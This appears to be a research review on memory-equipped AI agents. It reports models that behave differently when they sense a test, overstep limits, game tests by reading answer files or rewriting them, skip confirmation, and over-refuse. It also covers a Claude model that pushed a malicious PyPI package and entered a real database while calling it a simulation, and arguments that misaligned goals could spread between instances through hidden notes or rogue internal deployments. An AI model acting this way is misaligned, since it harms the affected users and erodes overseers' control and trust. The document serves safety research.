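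Realistic tasks would not remove the clue that an empty memory store gives the agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A high-stakes request may look like a test even in deployment. If real users make the same requests, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents deployment reasonably well. The memory store is part of the environment, so it can differ between testing and deployment even when the tasks are identical.

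### Why recognising deployment may matter more

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a misaligned model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that it is in real use. Such a model could pass every test without recognising any of them, whereas one that misbehaved whenever it didn't notice a test would fail the first test it overlooked. Even if the model became confident in only 1% of high-stakes deployments, those might be enough for its purposes. The essay suggests that this confidence could come from context too rich and specific to fake easily, and three months of notes could well provide such context.

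Perfectly matched histories would not rule out every strategy. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, and the model misbehaves at random once in every 10,000 interactions. Its chance of passing them all is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

and at a million interactions a day it would then misbehave about 100 times daily. The difficulty for the model is carrying out such a plan without revealing it in its written reasoning. The essay lists external memory among the things that might help, though it considers no single one of them particularly likely.

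One reply to the essay questions the distinction between testing and deployment, because developers monitor many deployments and increasingly build tests from real work. A scheming model would need to know whether a particular action could backfire. An agent's history may help it judge that more directly than it helps it judge whether the session is a test, because the history can record whether past actions drew a response.

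### How well models recognise tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that some of them test whether models can tell test inputs from deployment inputs.

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The transcripts were split evenly between tests and real use, and between chat and agent work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agent transcripts, where human reviewers scored 0.996. On the chat transcripts, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans 0.81.

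Agent transcripts may have been easier to classify because they usually contain more of the surroundings. But many agent benchmarks also have giveaways, such as synthetic web pages or a secret code for the agent to find. The models guessed "test" too often, and some treated the researchers' question itself as a sign of a test. Much newer models are now available, so these scores are mainly useful as background.

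*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In all six, a probe at the best layer could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a similar scale. The models therefore contain this information, but this alone doesn't establish that they use it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were in a test.

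Other researchers count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety tests and deployment prompts. For the Beam model, the two rates were similar except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

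Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found much larger differences in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models in a safety test and in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and wrongly wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

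Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the real cases only approximately matched the test. Mistakes about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were in an evaluation did not change performance significantly, while naming the right purpose raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

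Claude Fable 5.2 may behave differently when told it is being tested. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one environment.

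*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness is better understood as a group of partly related phenomena than as one property that a model has or lacks. A probe, a direct question and a count of spontaneous remarks may therefore each measure something different, and their results need not agree.

None of these experiments varied the agent's memory. No published study seems to have given one model a full memory store, an empty store and no store on the same tasks and measured how often it concludes that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen compare the same models in tests and in real use, but real sessions can differ from tests in their tasks, tools and users as well as in their history. The idea that a history helps an agent recognise deployment is therefore an inference from the probability argument and from evidence that models notice artificial details.

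### Taking a real environment for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake, and in 2026 this contributed to attacks on real systems. Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to find a secret on a machine belonging to a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

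In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly but counted only what the original model wrote unprompted. Still, the original model attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and said nothing either way about only 27%, so silence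 can't explain most of the gap.

The copies that judged the evidence correctly had far less context than the model that misjudged it, so a lack of history doesn't easily explain the error. The context the model had built up during the run seems to have made its judgement worse.

Its answers also changed over the course of the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, this had dropped to about 15%. It fell to nearly zero after the harness first compacted the context, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. Compaction may therefore shift an agent's view of its situation in either direction. But the evidence comes from only two compactions in a single transcript, with no matched run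 that kept the full context.

The answers also may not fully reflect what the model had registered internally. The model accepted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found some signs of unstated doubt, which it treats as weak evidence.

Better information did not reliably change what the model did. Just as the model was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated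 way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A memory that the harness loads at the start of a long session could be hundreds of turns back by the time the agent needs it.

In another incident, an unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was inside a complete replica. One clue was a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds, which it considered too fast for a real connection. It counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece by itself counted 66%. The task was impossible to finish because its target had shut down, and this probably contributed. When the researchers replayed that moment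 and gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time.

In the other two incidents, the models did not know the limits of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, and it too treated outside systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 acted against the real target in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate fell to about 23% when a banner on the system stated that access was not permitted, and to zero after a firmer note from the operator. A record of what the agent's overseers had authorised might have helped here more than further evidence that the company was real.

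Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but noted that many training environments are simulations, which may incline models to conclude they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In terms of the Bayesian example, such a model starts with high odds on a simulation, so it needs more evidence to conclude that its situation is real. The overuse of "test" that Needham and colleagues found would fit this explanation.

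Later tests cannot easily settle the matter, because a model that believes a simulated replication is fake is, in a sense, right. In one replication, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way.

Anthropic did not vary memory or earlier history in any of these experiments, so the results can't show whether a record of past work would have prevented the incidents or made them worse. An agent with months of real customers and real consequences in its notes would have more reason to doubt that it was in a simulation than one whose notes came entirely from earlier exercises.

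A mistaken conclusion can also become part of the history. When the researchers challenged the unreleased model about its bias, it conceded in one sampled answer that its simulation theory was unsupported and promised to rewrite the relevant section of its notes file. If a model doesn't make such a correction, it could load the notes in a later session and start out believing that the real internet is a replica.

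## Does accumulated memory change how safely an agent behaves?

A note can be accurate and still lead an agent to do something its users wouldn't want. Suppose the coding agent asks for permission before deleting an old to-do file, and a developer tells it to go ahead without checking. The agent records that she doesn't want it to ask for confirmation. Two months later, someone asks it to change the account that receives the company's payments. With the note in its context, the agent may make the change without asking, whereas a fresh copy would have asked first.

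In 2026 several research groups tested whether memory accumulated during ordinary, harmless work makes agents less safe. Most found that it does, but the size of the effect varies greatly with what the harness stores and how it retrieves it.

### Why a rising count proves little

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) began with an email assistant working through a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The researchers counted a violation whenever the assistant leaked private information, made an unauthorized commitment, or gave harmful guidance.

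The total climbed over the months both for the assistant with a growing memory and for a copy with no memory, so the rise alone doesn't show that memory made the assistant worse. As Enron approached collapse, its staff sent more emails on more sensitive subjects, which gave any assistant more opportunities to go wrong.

The assistant with memory committed more violations than the same assistant without it. But the later emails also differed from the earlier ones, and a sensitive email gives a memory of any size more chances to do harm. A widening gap between the two assistants would therefore not show that a fuller memory is more dangerous.

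### The same requests against a growing store

To remove this problem, Al-Tawaha and colleagues put a fixed set of 40 test requests, or probes, to the agent at different points in its history:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first part of the stream, so that its memory fills up as it would in deployment.
2. Save that memory as a read-only snapshot, so that the test can't change it.
3. Give the agent all 40 probes.
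4. Give the same probes to a twin with the same model and settings but no memory.
5. Repeat the process with 200 more interactions in the store.

They called a violation memory-induced only if the agent's response was unsafe, the twin's was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. For a store built from ℓ interactions, the rate is

q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

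Since the probes never change, harder emails can't explain a rise in q.

The tests used Enron mailboxes and two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each. One synthetic stream came from a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and the other from a university registrar's office where many students had similar names and circumstances. On the synthetic streams, memory designs that searched widely and kept material for a long time reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A short-term memory that held only recent messages often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the stream became. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but also tended to rise.

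These rates are higher than everyday rates because the researchers chose harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory store grew.

Another reason the rates are too high is that the language model judging the responses flagged too many violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, of which the judge had labelled 161 as memory-induced violations, and agreed with only 81 of those labels. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every store size and so can't create a false trend. This is plausible but not certain, because one common error was to treat a student's own record, sent to that same student, as a leak, and a fuller store contains more records that the judge could mislabel this way.

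q also differs from the experience gap, G, because it counts the violations that memory causes and ignores any that it prevents, whereas G subtracts losses from gains. The annotator's labels cover both versions of each response, so they capture the prevented violations too. Of the 855 responses without memory, 83 were unsafe (9.7%), compared with 177 of those with memory (20.7%). On balance, memory roughly doubled the number of unsafe responses in this sample.

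Finally, the researchers tested whether the order of the history mattered. They first rearranged blocks of 50 interactions, then shuffled every interaction individually. The rates mostly still rose as the store grew. The main exception was MemTree, which files memories in a tree of summaries and did much less harm after the full shuffle. The store's contents apparently mattered more than the order in which the agent encountered them.

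### How harmless memories combine into a violation

The office assistants went wrong in three main ways, and in each case the stored material had been harmless where it came from.

- **Leakage between contexts.** A committee of outside creditors asked about a portfolio. The agent had a memory of an internal message that mentioned 85,088 active transactions, and it passed the number on.
- **Stale facts.** An email thread corrected the ZIP code in a postal address, but the agent used the old code from its memory.
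- **Merged summaries.** Two authorised emails gave one employee's severance pay as £15,000 and another's as £25,000. The memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

Wide searches make leakage more likely because a question about one diabetic patient closely resembles the notes about another. Al-Tawaha and colleagues link higher leakage rates to both wide searches and heavy use of summaries. Their effects are hard to separate with only eight designs, but one of the designs with a steep rise stored everything word for word and searched it purely by similarity, so leakage can rise without summaries.

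Tool-using agents can fail differently. The researchers tested OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw on 20 routine programming requests. In a typical case, the agent had written itself a note on how to run a health check, and following the note would expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the note the same and varied the amount of unrelated developer conversation around it in memory, from none to 20,000 tokens.

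Each credential was a unique string, so a program could detect exposure by searching the agent's replies, files and tool-call log, without a judge. Exposure became more common with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, or two requests compared with six. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

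Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose two explanations. Safety instructions may lose influence as they become a smaller part of the context, or the agent may come to treat credentials as ordinary because its memory is full of routine conversations about configuration files and services. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the added text was both long and full of such conversations. Adding 20,000 tokens about cookery instead would have helped separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

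### Lessons in how to finish a task

A different experiment does separate length from content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models. They let agents build up memory from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful requests and recorded how often the agents complied.

In one set-up, Agent Workflow Memory extracted procedures in advance and did not update them afterwards. All seven models became less safe on all three safety benchmarks. In the other, ReasoningBank kept adding lessons as the agent worked. To check whether the longer context was the cause, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

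| Model | Before | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made almost no difference, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the change. GPT-4o also carried out more harmful requests when it retrieved more lessons for each task, even though all the lessons came from harmless work.

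The researchers read the cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some lessons described actions that are fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a kitchen. Others were generic procedures for getting a job done. Both kinds cover how to proceed but rarely when to stop. An agent that has only recorded successes at harmless tasks has no examples of a good refusal.

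Part of the decline, however, came from a gain in skill. In some cases, an agent without memory had failed to carry out a harmful request only because it got the output format wrong, and the lessons taught it the right format. This accounted for 9% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 cases on BrowserART and 39% in the household simulation. The agent was no more willing to do harm, but it had become better at following instructions of every kind. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, though it may not matter much to anyone affected by the result.

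In the household simulation, the rate of harmful actions rose quickly as the agents began to collect lessons, then stayed high, and no model's rate returned to its starting level. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to fall.

### A permission that outgrows its task

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a closely related problem. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested almost exactly the situation of the coding agent and the payment account. An agent carried out one of 20 minor chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. The first time it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

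The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In some tasks the agent should have checked with the user, and in others it could have found the problem with a check of its own. Without a memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they did just as much harm in everyday tasks. They also made agents skip checks that would not have involved the user.

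An agent can exceed a user's permission by writing a note that covers more situations than the user allowed, or by acting on the note in situations the note doesn't cover. Suppose a user lets the agent skip a check only for file clean-ups, and 30% of later tasks are something else. If the note leaves out that condition, an agent that follows the note exactly will skip the check in that 30% of tasks, which it would never do if the condition were included.

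Most of the notes left out the condition, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Similarly, when users asked the agent to prioritise speed on the task at hand, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

To find out how much of the harm came from writing the note, Liang and colleagues also gave agents the raw transcript of the chore instead. A transcript can't broaden what the user said, so any harm it causes must arise while the agent is acting. Unsafe actions still rose, to between 10% and 60%, but notes usually raised them further. For tasks with a single item, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts did. When the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts were often just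 as harmful as notes. Keeping the original record therefore only partly solves the safety problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that original records worked better than rewritten lessons, but they measured accuracy on puzzles.

These rates describe the agent's behavior once the note is in the context, because the harness loaded it automatically. The researchers also built every later task to fall outside the permission. In a memory store with hundreds of entries, a search prompted by a payment request might not find a note about deleting files. But harnesses that load a user's preferences at the start of every session would include it each time.

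### When memory changes an agent's judgement

Memory can also distort an agent's opinions. Liang and colleagues had users describe a painful event, such as the loss of a pet, and ask for kindness. The researchers later had the agents compare pairs of poems and attributed the weaker poem in each pair to the user. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem in 21% of pairs without memory and in 55% with its notes.

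Other users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, for example before an exam they failed. Given the notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 reported non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Experience can therefore make an agent too harsh as well as too agreeable, and a tester who looks for drift in only one direction could miss drift in the other.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured similar effects in 18 models used as chat assistants, without tools. Each test put 4 to 16 facts about a user into the system prompt, followed by a question. In 200 tests, the facts came from one part of the user's life and had no bearing on the question, which was about another part. The median model failed 53% of these tests by bringing in irrelevant memories. In another 200, the facts included the user's beliefs or self-image, and the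 question called for an objective answer. The median model failed about 97% of these by deferring to the user.

Those numbers need some care. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any one of three responses was bad. If every test were equally difficult, a model with a 22% chance of failure per response would fail

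1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53%

of the tests. If instead some tests always went wrong and others never did, the failure rate per response would be the full 53%. The true figure for a typical model probably lies between the two.

When the researchers randomly swapped memories between users as a control, irrelevant memories affected the answers 2 to 12 times less often, so the effect depended on the particular facts in memory. Turning memory off also substantially reduced deference to the user. Models differed a great deal. GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of the tests of irrelevant memories but 59% of those on deference.

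### Learning to cheat from one task to the next

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. An agent could naturally learn this from experience, because a shortcut that worked once will probably work again.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena to measure this. In one experiment, models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and everything from earlier games stayed in the context. The models could also browse a small file system where a hidden file contained the answer, and the software recorded any attempt to open that file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has since applied the same principle to command-line tasks.

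Each model played 20 series of ten games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did, often only after several games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in the same series.

The late start is weak evidence of learning. A model with a constant 5% chance of finding the file in each game would find it at least once in 40% of ten-game series (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if it remembered nothing. The repetition is much better evidence, because every series began with the same model and the same instructions. After the first success, the context contained the location of the answers and an example of using them. A test that wiped the context after each game would remove both, and each instance of cheating would appear as an isolated event.

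It is less clear whether the models knew they were doing something wrong. The benchmark's standard instructions explain the game's rules but don't forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open one out of curiosity, but they consider repeated use hard to explain by curiosity. Some models also acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. In separate single-game tests, an explicit ban on hacking reduced it in all five models but didn't eliminate it.

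An agent can also learn to cheat from legitimate work. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten repairs in a row. In each, the code was correct and locked against changes, but its test was out of date, so the agent was right to update the test. The agents often wrote a note like "when a test disagrees, update the test".

The next tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass them only by violating the specification, so every pass is cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of the tasks without memory and in 74% with its notes, while memory barely affected Claude Fable 5.

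The researchers also built 50 cases in which the test was right and the locked code contained a broken safeguard. In one, the code gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Agents with notes from the earlier repairs rewrote such tests to pass, which hid the fault. They were applying a procedure that had been sound in the earlier repairs, where the code was correct, and nobody had rewarded them for cheating.

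### Biased feedback and misleading memories

So far, the agents' experience has been accurate. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading memories, such as an account of a medicine working well that didn't mention who shouldn't take it. Attackers can also plant harmful memories, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the large field of research on this.

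Each test in *MemEvoBench* had three rounds of related requests, and the agent's response to each round went into its memory before the next. In 108 tests, the requests were for advice on subjects such as health and finance, and in 83 they involved workflows with tools. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution.

Averaged over nine models and both kinds of test, the failure rate rose from 76% in the first round to 80% in the third without feedback, and from about 75% to 88% with it. The requests were the same in both cases, so feedback probably caused the extra 8 points in the third round. This is a realistic concern for the coding agent, because developers often thank an agent for finishing quickly and rarely for stopping to ask.

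The effect of memory itself is less straightforward. Xie and colleagues ran some models without memory and also with A-MEM, a system of linked notes. These are the failure rates for Qwen3-32B without feedback, in percent:

| Test and memory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no memory | 50.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| Advice, simple store | 85.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
| Advice, A-MEM | 91.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
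| Workflows, no memory | 78.3 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Workflows, simple store | 77.1 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Workflows, A-MEM | 60.2 | 71.1 | 72.3 |

As with the Enron emails, failures rose over time even for an agent with no memory, presumably because the later requests were harder. Misleading memories clearly made the advice worse. For workflows, though, the simple store made almost no difference, and A-MEM lowered the failure rate by 12 to 18 points compared with no memory. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, showed the same pattern. The reason is unclear, but the store also contained correct workflows, and A-MEM may have been better at bringing them to the model's attention.

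### When memory makes an agent safer

Besides the A-MEM result, Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that memory can help. They repeated their experiment with harmful tasks mixed into the agents' experience. Safety declined further when the memory recorded only cases in which the agent had carried out those tasks. The decline was much smaller when the memory included refusals, even alongside those cases.

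The remembered refusals that gave this protection also led agents to complete fewer harmless tasks. A record of a refusal doesn't show which feature of the request made refusing right, so the agent may refuse anything that looks similar. It then applies a prohibition too broadly, as happened with the permission to skip confirmation.

Several recent designs are meant to store the missing condition. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory for a safety filter in which each entry lists the circumstances that make a request unsafe and the exceptions that make it safe. After a wrong decision, including an unnecessary refusal, a model can make the entry more precise or delete it. The rules for writing memories in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) give priority to narrow lessons that preserve both usefulness and caution. They also distinguish ordinary failures from safety interventions. An agent may learn to try another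 method after a timeout, but it must not record a way around a safety block.

Such entries also need enough evidence behind them. *LiSA* (2026), which concerns safety filters that learn from occasional corrections, notes that retrieving one wrong memory can cause a privacy leak or lead the filter to approve a dangerous action. A task-solving agent can often recover from a wrong memory, but a filter may have no chance to correct its error.

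Another approach, tested by Xie and colleagues, is to give agents a tool for correcting misleading memories before they answer. In the advice tests, where agents could also search the web to check facts, the first-round failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 19%. In the workflow tests, where agents had only the correction tool, it fell from 75% to 54%. Instructions to treat memories critically helped with advice but hardly at all with workflows. When Qwen3-32B used the correction tool with A-MEM, however, first-round workflow failures rose from 60% to 74%, which removed most of the benefit that A-MEM had brought.

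Limiting which memories are retrieved is a more direct control, but it can also exclude useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues varied how closely a memory had to resemble the question before the harness would include it. With the strictest setting, failures due to irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero and failures due to deference from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant became safer mostly by going without its memories. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures due to irrelevant ones fell to 31%, and failures to use helpful ones rose only from 19% to 27%. Deference hardly changed, probably because a user's beliefs often do look relevant to the question. In tests of five small models, *MemRiskBench* (2026) found that standard filtering of retrieved memories performed worse than no filtering.

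A harness could instead keep its memories and look for danger after each retrieval. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a detector that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories, and predicts a violation before the agent writes anything. It caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its F1 scores, which combine this share (the recall, R) with the share of warnings that were correct (the precision, P), were only 0.692 and 0.573. Solving

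F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

for P gives a precision of roughly 54% and 40%. About half of the warnings were therefore false alarms, at least by the labels of the same over-strict judge. A harness that answered without memory after every warning would often throw away useful material. Asking for a second check would cost less, but only if somebody, or another model, had time to do it.

In these experiments, the harmful cases tend to involve a memory kept without the conditions that originally applied to it. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern as legitimate information lasting longer, carrying more authority or applying more widely than intended. A safer note for the coding agent would record that one developer, on a certain date, waived confirmation for deleting stale to-do files in one repository. The transcript results of Liang and colleagues suggest that this would prevent many of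 the unsafe actions but not all, since an agent can still infer a general rule from a specific case. They also found that ratings of how broad a note was did not reliably predict how much harm it would do. A reviewer who reads the memory store can correct the worst entries, but would still have to run the agent to find out how it acts on the rest.

A correction may also come too late. By the time a developer notices the note about confirmation, the agent may have turned it into a general rule during consolidation, or into a script that makes changes without asking. Chen and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and found plenty of work on blocking bad memories, but little evidence on how to repair everything an agent has derived from them.

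## Can a new session inherit what other instances have learned?

If the coding agent is one of twenty that share a memory store, its note about confirmation can reach agents that never worked with the developer who gave the permission. An instance is one running copy of a model, and one that started a minute ago may already have access to months of other instances' notes. Its session is new, but it isn't a fresh copy, because its state isn't empty. In the experience gap G(n), n must therefore be the number of updates the whole group has made to the store, including those made before this instance started.

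*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two forms of long-term memory that instances can share. One is a memory bank that every instance can read and edit, stored either as text or as lists of numbers taken from the model's internal activity. The other is the information that builds up in codebases and Slack workspaces as work gets done. Switching off an agent's memory feature removes only the memory bank. The agent still reads comments and instruction files in the repository, which are part of its environment.

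Instructions left over from earlier work can also affect how new agents run. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a case from the company's August 2026 Risk Report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of leftover instructions, the new agents skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out when the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident.

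### One lesson in a hundred sessions

The note about confirmation could spread through the company like this:

1. On Monday, the session that had permission to delete the old to-do file writes its note in the shared store.
2. On Tuesday, four other sessions get clean-up tasks, and their searches return the note. All four skip confirmation, and nobody objects. One of them adds "no confirmation needed" to a script in the repository, and another passes the advice to the agent that handles releases.
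3. That night, a consolidation process that covers all the agents merges the five cases into one rule, "this team prefers agents to act without asking". It puts the rule in the index that the harness loads at the start of every session.
4. On Wednesday, a hundred sessions start with the rule in their context. One of them has to change the account that receives the company's payments.

The developer gave permission for only one file. By Wednesday, five cases seem to support the rule, although four of those sessions were only following the first. Unless the store records where each entry came from, a reviewer can't tell whether the entries are independent evidence or copies. Deleting Monday's note would also no longer be enough to remove the rule.

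The lesson spreads mostly in the third step, when it enters the index and every new session receives it. Before that, it reaches only sessions that search for something similar, and it could easily have spread no further. A company would want a shared store because the same process would spare the other nineteen agents from discovering the need for Redis on their own.

Agents don't always use what other agents produce. When Anthropic simulated teams of 10 to 80 agents building computer games, code sharing stayed low for every model. As the teams grew, a smaller fraction of proposed changes made it into the project, and giving agents specialised roles or a chief executive made little difference. But an agent will still read a line that the harness puts in its context, even if it rarely reuses other agents' code.

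### How a rare goal could become a common one

A permission that spreads too far is a mistake about what users want. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that something more serious could spread in the same way: a misaligned goal, meaning one that the developers would reject.

The argument's premise is that a model with mostly good motivations may adopt a dangerous goal in rare situations. Like the model that misbehaves once in every 10,000 interactions, such a model could pass its tests and still go wrong every day in deployment. Redwood Research suggests that a model might consider ambitious strategies only when it is clearly working in the real world, with more computing power within reach and more people to influence. In that case, ordinary tests might never trigger the behavior, and running more of them might not help.

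The next premise is that some goals encourage their own spread. An agent that wants to achieve something over the long term has a reason to give other instances the same goal, because they will then work towards it too. A simple model shows why this matters. Let r be the average number of further sessions that write a lesson down again because of each session that holds it. If r is constant and below 1, a lesson that starts in one session reaches, on average,

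1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

sessions in total. That is two sessions for r = 0.5 and ten for r = 0.9. If r is above 1, the lesson can keep spreading until it runs out of sessions to reach. A tip about Redis gets passed on when somebody happens to need it, whereas an agent with a long-term goal might raise r deliberately. A goal could therefore start out rare and still become common.

The earlier essay gives the example of an AI system that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves later instances a note that people can't read, to make those instances care more about the subject. Over a long deployment, these notes might make the concern strong enough to motivate secret action against the developer. Redwood Research adds that such a motive might be justifiable.

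Finally, the goal needs a way to spread from one instance to another. For today's models, this is mostly text that several instances read, such as a shared codebase or pages on the internet. The spread doesn't have to be planned, since an instance could imitate behaviour it finds in its context. In more extreme versions, an instance sets up an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's computers, known as a rogue internal deployment, and then alters other instances' memory files or system prompts, or tampers with the servers that run them.

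If all these premises hold, a model could honestly pass its tests before release and later work against its developers in most contexts. Redwood Research considers this easier for a model than deceptive alignment, in which the model is already misaligned during training and has to hide it through most of training and testing. In deployment-time spread, the misalignment may not exist yet when auditors examine the model.

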